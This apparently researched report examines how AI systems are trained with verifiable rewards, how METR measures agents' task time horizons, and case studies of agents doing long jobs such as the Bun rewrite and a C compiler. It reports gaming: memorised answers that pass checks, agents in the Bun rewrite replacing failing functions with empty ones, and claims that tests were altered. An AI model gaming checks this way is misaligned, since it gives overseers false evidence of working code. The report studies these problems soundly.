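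*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, warns that developers' training data came to target earlier versions of the test. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds that people, too, approach these games by analogy with things they know, and calls for games that defeat such analogies. So the test shows that models can learn new games of a recognisable kind with very little practice, which no self-play program could do, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that resemble nothing in their training.

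### From winning a game to passing a test

The models that did so well on ARC-AGI-3 are language models, not descendants of AlphaZero, but like the game programs they are trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, developers replace the reward for winning with a *verifiable reward*, a score from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running the code against a set of tests.

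Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the middle value of a list of numbers. A widely used method for training a model on this task is group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One training step goes like this.

The model first writes, say, eight solutions. It picks each *token*, a word or piece of a word, partly at random according to its probabilities, so the solutions differ. The checker then runs every solution on lists whose middle value is already known. A solution that passes all the tests gets a reward *r* of 1, and the others get 0. Suppose two of the eight pass.

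Next, the training procedure works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each solution that passed gets an *A* of about +1.73 and each one that failed gets about −0.58.

Finally, the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to increase the average over the eight solutions of

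*A* × log *p*(solution | task)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to writing that whole solution when it sees the task. The adjustment makes every token in the two successful solutions a little more likely and every token in the six failures a little less likely. In practice, developers also limit how far one step can change the model. Then the model moves on to other problems, and over many thousands of them it comes to favour habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking its work or trying a second approach.

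The reward does not identify which habits helped, so if a successful solution includes a page of useless reasoning, the training step makes that more likely too. The useful parts stand out only over many attempts. The checker also rewards anything that passes, so a function that recognises the test lists and returns memorised answers gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

If all eight solutions fail or all eight pass, they have the same reward, so every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The most useful problems are ones the model sometimes solves, which is also why AdA's training software selected tasks of medium difficulty.

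### Where the generality came from

A self-play program can start from random moves because somebody wins every game of Go, however badly both sides play. Even its first games therefore contain some information about which moves are better. Random text, however, almost never passes a programming test. A network choosing at random from 32,000 word pieces, the number Gato used, would have about one chance in 10⁹⁰ of writing a particular 20-piece program. Many other programs would also be correct, but so few compared with the number of possible texts that a billion random attempts would almost certainly all fail.

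Pretraining on text solves this problem. A model that has learned to predict code and mathematics already writes plausible solutions, and some of them are right. In January 2025, DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards straight after pretraining. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. It could improve so much because it already solved about one problem in six before this training.

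Text also covers far more of life than any game does, from contracts and tax to cooking and Minecraft. This breadth helped SIMA 2 understand instructions in games. DeepMind trained it on game instructions only in English, but it could also follow them in French, German and Chinese, and it understood that an axe emoji next to a tree emoji meant chopping down a tree. When told to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it went to the red one. SIMA 1 had learned its language only from descriptions of play, and could not understand words that weren't in them.

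But pretraining was not enough by itself. Without training on play, the small Gemini model completed only 3.2% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training games, and a larger one 7.0%, even after the team had worked hard on the instructions. Similarly, a model that has read a lot about running projects may still need practice running them.

People who think skill at games transferred to other work can point out that the training loop is much the same for both. The first AlphaGo, like today's language models, imitated people before it learned from results. Games also showed that this kind of training could make a system better than the people it had imitated, which gave developers a reason to spend heavily on it elsewhere.

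But transfer usually means using what was learned on one task to do better on another, and nothing AlphaZero learned about chess went into a language model. The method was only partly the same too, because AlphaZero learned from a search that improved on its first choices at every move, while the training step above uses only the final score. The idea of making rewarded actions more likely is older than any of these programs. Ronald Williams published a version of it in 1992.

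The SIMA team also measured directly how learning to play in ten virtual worlds affected a language model's other abilities. The fully trained SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini model on all three tests, by 8% on coding, 15% on competition mathematics and 20% on hard science questions. The team considers these losses modest, and they may come more from the focus on keyboard and mouse actions than from the games themselves.

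Games mostly contributed a way of training, while the breadth of AI systems' skills came from text. Whether the forecast holds across most kinds of work therefore depends less on how closely office work resembles chess than on whether developers can find enough tasks for the systems to practise on and reliable ways to score them. Improvement at work that no program can check would have to carry over from training on checkable work.

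## How long a job can AI finish, and how is that measured?

Kwa and colleagues built METR's first time-horizon test from 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. These are some of them:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four file names belongs to a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
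| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip |

An hour is about the shortest length at which such a task could be a worthwhile project of its own.

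To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gave them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asked them to work as fast as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On tasks of a minute or more, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful ones, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (√(1 × 4)), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no times from people and used their own estimates.

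The agents then tried each task about eight times. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure, even on tasks that produce a graded score. To succeed on each of seven machine-learning research problems, for example, an agent had to match the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours.

### Reading off the horizon

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes the decline with a curve:

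*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task, and *t* is how long the task takes a human. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when *x* is zero. A computer finds the *h* and *β* that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

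The formula is easier to use when written in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*

Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so 5^*β* must equal 4, which makes *β* about 0.86. If this agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its odds of finishing a task that takes one work month (167 hours) are (40/167)^0.86, or about 0.29, which is a 23% chance of success.

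The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human time that a task contains. Its chance of success then halves with each additional *h* of human time:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The chance of finishing a job would follow this curve if the job had many equally risky steps and every step had to succeed. On this curve, an AI with a 40-hour horizon has only about a 6% chance of finishing a work-month task.

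| Human time of the task | METR's curve, *β* = 0.86 | Ord's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 1 work month | 23% | 6% |
| 3 work months | 10% | 0.02% |

The curves nearly agree on short tasks, but METR's is much more favourable to the agent on three-month jobs. Ord's is more favourable when the agent must be highly reliable. To finish tasks of one work month 98% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 34 work months on Ord's curve and about 92 on METR's.

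### Which curve is right?

On Ord's curve, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of a fourth to a sixth, but this may not count against Ord's curve, because they read both horizons off METR's own curve, whose slope depends heavily on how agents do on very easy tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to the same model, a fivefold gap would shrink to about 1.6-fold, narrower than the roughly threefold gap on Ord's curve.

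*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares both kinds of curve on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing short programs. Both curves gave almost the same ranking of AI models and roughly similar horizons, so the results on these problems don't show which curve is better.

Having an agent repeat a task helps test whether fatal mistakes strike at random. If they did, an agent that failed a task would often succeed on the next try. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems usually either passed a task every time or failed it every time. This happened in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if attempts were independent. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between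 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A 50% success rate is therefore less useful than it sounds. If every attempt were a coin toss, five tries would give a 97% chance of at least one success. But if an agent always fails a third of the tasks, it can't complete more than 67% of them, however many times it tries.

Differences between tasks also change Ord's calculation. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing each task in one half of all 40-hour tasks and a 10% chance in the other half, averaging 50%. If its hourly failure rate on each kind of task stays constant as tasks get longer, it would finish about 64% of the easier work-month tasks and almost none of the harder ones, or 32% overall. As long as the mix of tasks is the same at every length, these differences can only raise the figure above Ord's 6%.

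That suggests 6% is too low, but it doesn't show that 23% is right. When METR compared the curves in March 2026, its test had no task longer than 30 hours, so both figures are extrapolations to jobs more than five times as long as any it had tested an agent on.

### The results since 2025

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years the best horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled at about the same rate, every 204 days, but it was four to six times shorter, so o3 could complete only tasks of roughly 20 to 30 minutes with 80% reliability.

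The researchers trusted the doubling time more than any one model's horizon. If the long tasks in the test happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the rate of growth changes much less.

They also read through failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from 2023 kept repeating an action that did not work. The 2024 model o1 did this in only 2 of 32. Half of the o1 failures came from giving up too early, though o1's failures were on harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones.

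In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. On this set, the best horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161. The old set gave 165 days for the same period, so replacing part of the test shortened the doubling time by a fifth. Most of the difference came from new estimates for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

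Later models came close to the upper limit of what the test can measure. Lee reports that METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Mythos Preview's horizon at roughly 16 hours.

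METR extended the test in a November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and found that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week. The longest time horizon is doubling about every 110 days.

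| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
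| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | about 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | – |

The figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so its current estimates may differ somewhat.

The table roughly agrees with the reported doubling time. If a work week is 40 hours, the best horizon grew twentyfold between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It doubled 4.3 times in about 17 months, or once every four months. The pace seems to have picked up since the 2025 paper, but some of the apparent change since January may come from the new tasks, as it did in Time Horizon 1.1.

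A 40-hour horizon is a little over two doublings short of a work month, which is close to the task length in the forecast, at least for self-contained software tasks and a 50% success rate. On speed, METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. That is far less than the hundredfold speedup the forecast implies.

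### Few long tasks

The original test had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and it also had few tasks at some shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, points out that one model's results in the two-to-four-hour range came from only six tasks. Most were from cybersecurity contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model got no better at other long tasks.

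METR responded by adding tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and this narrowed the error ranges. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

A shortage of hard tasks also explains the wide range for Claude Opus 4.6. METR can set an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the test includes enough tasks that the model fails, and Lee explains that this model had solved some of the hardest. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original trend had taken contractors eight hours or less, and that it would have to build new ones as models improved.

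Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR usually has about four people attempt a task. Four attempts at a single work-month task would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the time people spent on the original test, and some of the attempts would probably fail. As the horizon gets longer, METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would take.

### Successes that don't count

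Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes an automatic check by cheating, for instance with memorised answers. METR looks for such cases using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and change the scores where necessary. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on.

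These reviews can change the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent appears to complete 60% of 40-hour tasks, and reviewers then reject one success in six, which leaves 50%. With a *β* of 0.86, its horizon falls from 64 hours to 40. Reviewers have to be most careful on the longest tasks, where there are few results and a person needs the most time to understand what the agent did.

### Whose hours?

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR says most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A more ordinary group might have needed longer, which would have raised every model's horizon. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts, because the people it timed knew less about each task than professionals usually know about their own work.

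ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human completion times could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because the times of successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail.

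ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people worked on the harder tasks. If they did, METR's human times at the top of the scale are shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and the horizon has grown faster than METR's trend.

Familiarity with a project makes a bigger difference than any of these corrections. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio holds elsewhere, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to about two to eight hours of work for someone who knows the software well. An agent's horizon would then have to double two to four more times to cover a month of a maintainer's work than to cover a month of a contractor's.

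METR responds that readers should think of its hours as those of a new employee or a freelancer. That is a fair description of the measurement, but a company that wants to replace a month of its own staff's work has to convert those hours into staff hours. The ratio of newcomers' hours to staff hours may be smaller for longer jobs, because a contractor who spends a month on a project gets to know it, but nobody has measured this.

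Witkin also calls the tasks contrived, and concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace office workers. He notes that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues did, however, find similar rates of progress on both halves. Witkin's doubt about office work in general is reasonable, but he goes too far in suggesting that the benchmark may reveal nothing of substance, since the doubling time barely changed when ErnestScribbler varied the human times.

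### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 3 to 30 minutes looks as big as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two increases are equally hard for AI. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks by looking at which of 26 AI systems had solved it, then compared these estimates with how long the tasks take humans.

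Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were typically not much harder for AI. Below and above that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check this, Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve that could flatten where the data did, and used it to predict results on tasks they had left out of the fitting. This curve did better on all 12 of their measures than a version of METR's curve that forces difficulty to rise evenly.

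The correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models Nguyen and Fithian studied, the old and new curves are nearly the same. They also calculated an ability score for each AI system without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart is therefore a good record of how much the models have improved, even where its figures in minutes are misleading. This also means that the recent growth from hours to a work week reflects more improvement per doubling than the growth from 3 minutes to 30 did.

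Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the 228-task set should follow the same pattern. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above 30 hours, models could go from tasks that take work weeks to tasks that take work months sooner than the trend suggests. If difficulty instead rises more steeply there, perhaps because long projects contain decisions whose consequences appear only weeks later, the horizon could grow more slowly even if models kept improving at the same rate.

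## Has AI already done months of work in hours?

AI systems have already finished several jobs that people say would take a person months or years, although the best agents' time horizon is only about a work week. The published cases are single successes, and in most of them many agents worked together on a carefully prepared job. A few of these systems produced a first result within hours, but reliable results usually took longer.

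### Two large programs

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had AI agents rewrite Bun, a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs that has 22 million downloads a month. He wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because mistakes in how Bun handled memory had caused leaks and occasional crashes, and Rust's compiler rejects code with many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate its 535,496 lines. The agents took 11 days, and the computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner is not a neutral judge, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model behind the agents.

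He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had it write up the conclusions as a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked through all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors and a fourth corrected them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. None of the code worked yet. The agents then fixed some 16,000 compiler errors, and then the failures in Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks.

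Sumner watched over the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, they kept undoing each other's work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. Each time, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself.

He merged the new version into the main code once it passed the whole test suite, and says nobody skipped or deleted any tests. But Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Users also reported faults that the Zig version did not have.

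Sumner did not yet trust the new version enough to release it. He announced a release for 7 July and then postponed it several times, as Piirainen recounts in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The Bun team released it on 20 August, 109 days after the rewrite began (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). Lockwood shows in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) that agents and Anthropic staff kept working on the code after the merge, so the full cost was more than $165,000. His total of nearly $800,000 is a rough guess based on spending of $10,000 a day.

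Cutting a year to 11 days is a 33-fold speed-up, but cutting it to 109 days is only a little over threefold. The lower figure somewhat understates the agents' speed-up, because the release also included new features and fixes for more than 2,900 issues.

Anthropic had tried a different kind of programming job in February, writing a compiler from scratch. A compiler turns the code programmers write into a form a computer can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote one for the C language in two weeks, for just under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines, can compile the core of the Linux operating system, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that let the agents work without him. He doesn't estimate how long the job would have taken people. The speed-up would be hundredfold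 if the compiler would have taken one person about 17 years of work.

The agents' compiler can't yet replace a real one. Even at its best setting, it produces slower programs than GCC, a standard free compiler, does with all optimization turned off. It also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC chips. Carlini tried hard to fix such problems, but new features kept breaking old ones. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers and languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One of his main points, listed in *22nd February 2026* (Willison, 2026), is that AI is taking over rewriting and translating code. Bun's translation three months later fits that view.

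### Research results

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, comes closer to doing a month's work in hours. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research goal, and it runs for up to 12 hours. In each of about 20 rounds, up to ten agents analyse data or read papers. Kosmos adds their findings to a shared record and uses it to choose the next round's tasks. For their paper *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked seven academic groups that had worked with the company how long they would have needed to produce the findings of a full run. The average answer was 6.14 months, or about 1,000 working hours, which would make a 12-hour run 85 times as fast.

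One run used chemical measurements from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. Kosmos found the same main chemical change as the researchers, who had not yet published their work. The researchers had already done the experiment, so Kosmos only had to analyze the data.

Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based directly on data analysis, but only 57.9% for those that interpreted the data and the literature together, which are often the ones a scientist wants most. Someone therefore has to find the roughly one in five statements that are wrong. If that took a scientist two 40-hour weeks, the speed-up would fall from 85-fold to 11-fold.

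AI has an advantage in mathematics because a computer can check proofs written in a language such as Lean. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. According to The Next Web, roughly 10,000 agents worked on the proof at once for about 88 hours, which cost millions of dollars. Putting the proof into checkable form and verifying it took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Nobody knows how long people would have needed. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied, so some of the work may have been done before those 88 hours.

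In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. A computer has already done most of the checking for these, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

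People still have to check the other results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. He considered seven relevant, found only one with a Lean proof, and expects mathematicians to need time to accept the results.

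The best-known claim from business comes from Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that AI agents were doing in hours or days finance research that used to take people with advanced degrees weeks or months. *Ken Griffin says everyone is misinterpreting the AI revolution* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a system, built by one of his staff, that reads an academic finance paper, reproduces its results and tests them on new data. Griffin says it takes two to three hours per paper, while an expert takes six to eight weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is a speed-up of 80 to 160 times. He gave no failure rate or cost. The reproduced results can be checked against the published ones, but the tests on new data have no known answer.

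### Where the speed came from

AI systems can finish sooner than people because each agent works faster, agents don't stop at night, or many work at once. The table compares four of the cases. The last column assumes that the largest number of agents ran the whole time, so the true figures are probably lower.

| Job | Estimated human time | Clock time | Agents at once | Agent-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
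| Bun, up to the merge | 6,000 hours | 264 hours | 64 | 17,000 |
| C compiler | – | 336 hours | 16 | 5,400 |
| One Kosmos run | 1,000 hours | 12 hours | 10 | 120 |
| Navier–Stokes proof | – | 88 hours | 10,000 | 880,000 |

If Sumner's guess is right and all 64 agents ran throughout, each did only about a third as much per hour as an engineer would have. The rate was low because the agents spent most of their time reviewing and repairing what they had written. At their peak they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, fast enough to produce all 780,000 lines of the Rust version in ten hours.

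The speed-up therefore came from using many agents and running them around the clock. Using 64 agents instead of three engineers gives a factor of 21, and working all 730 hours in a month instead of 167 gives another 4.4. Together these would make the job 93 times faster, but each agent worked at about a third of an engineer's pace, so the work up to the merge went 33 times faster.

If the academic groups' estimates are right, each hour a Kosmos agent worked replaced more than eight hours of a scientist's work. This isn't directly comparable with the figure for Bun, because the Bun agents' hours include fixing the code until it passed its tests, while Kosmos leaves the checking to the scientist.

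Adding agents helps only if they can work on different things. Carlini's agents began with hundreds of failing tests, so each could work on a different one. When they moved on to the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that different agents found different bugs. This was possible only because GCC, a finished compiler, already existed. The Navier–Stokes effort used so many agents that one agent working alone would have needed up to a century to work the same number of hours.

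### Why the estimates can mislead

Nobody timed people doing the same jobs, so the human times in all these cases are estimates, mostly by people with some stake in the result. Different methods can give quite different estimates. For Kosmos, Mitchener and colleagues also estimated the human time by counting tasks. They allowed 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 data analyses, about 707 hours in all. At the 174 hours per month they assumed, that is 4.1 months, a third less than the academic groups' estimate.

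Counting tasks can overstate how long a person would need, because it includes everything Kosmos did, even work a person could have skipped. An expert in the field might reach the same findings after reading 150 papers and running 50 analyses. That would take about 138 hours, or less than a work month.

Some comparisons also mix up working time and calendar time. Salesforce, a business software company, says that AI agents helped it move 33 software interfaces to a new system in 13 days, compared with an estimated 231 person-days the old way. The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days* repeats the company's figure of 18 times faster. But a person-day is one person's work for one day, and the 13 days don't show how many people were involved. If three engineers worked throughout, they put in 39 person-days, about a sixth of the estimate.

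The time a mathematics problem has been open can be a poor measure of the human work needed to solve it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which he said had been open for decades. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, the website that listed them as open did so only because its owner didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Even when a problem has been unsolved for 50 years, people may have spent only a few weeks working on it.

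Most of these figures leave out failed attempts. OpenAI did disclose that it gave its model about 4,000 problems to get 372 groups of results. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each success took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning, counting failures, instead of three. That is still very little for research mathematics. But someone who needs one particular problem solved would care more about the success rate, which was roughly one in eleven. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae.

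The costs can also leave out human work. For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing needed to find the solutions at about $2,000 in total. That doesn't include the time people then spent working with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

Finally, people mostly publish the projects that worked. Carlini is unusual in describing earlier failures. He had given the same compiler project to previous Claude models, and the best of them could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. If he had written only about the final attempt, readers might have concluded that agents could do this sort of job reliably.

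### METR's trials with programmers

A randomised trial avoids several of these problems. From February to June 2025, METR studied experienced programmers working on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Easy tasks were therefore equally likely to end up in either group, and nobody had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

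Tasks took 19% longer when programmers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the programmers thought AI had sped them up. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work, on projects they knew well. That is a reason to allow a wide margin of error around Sumner's estimate for a year of work that nobody did.

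METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to help a little. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

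But METR considers these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

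If a programmer keeps even one task out of a trial, the results can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of about a third. If the programmer leaves out the long task, the trial would show no saving.

The experiment had other problems too. One programmer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to allow for differences between tasks and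 programmers, and estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

### How both results can be true

Timing explains some of the difference between METR's results and the dramatic cases. The first trial ended almost a year before Sumner started on Bun, and the models improved a great deal in between. Already in 2025, a participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that an AI slowdown was plausible for their work a few months earlier but much harder to believe by then.

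The jobs were also very different. The programmers in METR's trials worked on ordinary tasks in their own projects, where they already knew much of what an agent would have to find out. Sumner, Carlini and Griffin's team each picked jobs that suited agents better than most of a programmer's usual work does. Each job had something to check the work against, such as Bun's old tests, GCC or a published finance paper, and the two programming jobs could keep many agents busy at once.

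Salesforce reports an 18-fold speed-up on its migration project, but it also reports that its developers completed only 51% more work items in April 2026 than a year before. Speeding up one kind of job can't save more time than people used to spend on it.

Sometimes AI does work that might have taken people months but saves nobody that time, because nobody would have done the work without AI. Sumner says that his team would never have spent a year rewriting Bun, and would have kept fixing its bugs one at a time. Griffin says that Citadel has not cut any jobs because of its new system and that its researchers will take on more problems instead.

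## Does success on tests carry over to judgement and to real jobs?

The jobs that AI agents have finished fastest came with something to check the work against, and so do nearly all the tasks in METR's time-horizon test. One reason is that grading the results by hand would take so long. The 2025 version had 104 tasks that take people a minute or more, so sixteen models making eight attempts at each would produce about 13,000 results. If a person needed half an hour to grade each one, the grading would take about 6,700 hours, more than twice as long as people spent on all their own attempts at the tasks. A scoring program costs almost nothing to run and applies the same standard every time.

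Automatic scoring only works if the instructions define success precisely. When a manager asks for a clearer quarterly report, two good employees may hand in very different documents, and a program can't check whether either is what the manager wanted. A test designer therefore asks for something exact, such as a table with given columns. The task also has to make sense to strangers, because METR times people who have never seen the project. So the designer leaves out the office history, the abandoned attempts and the colleague who has to approve the result. These choices make the scores more reliable, but they also remove much of what most people deal with at work.

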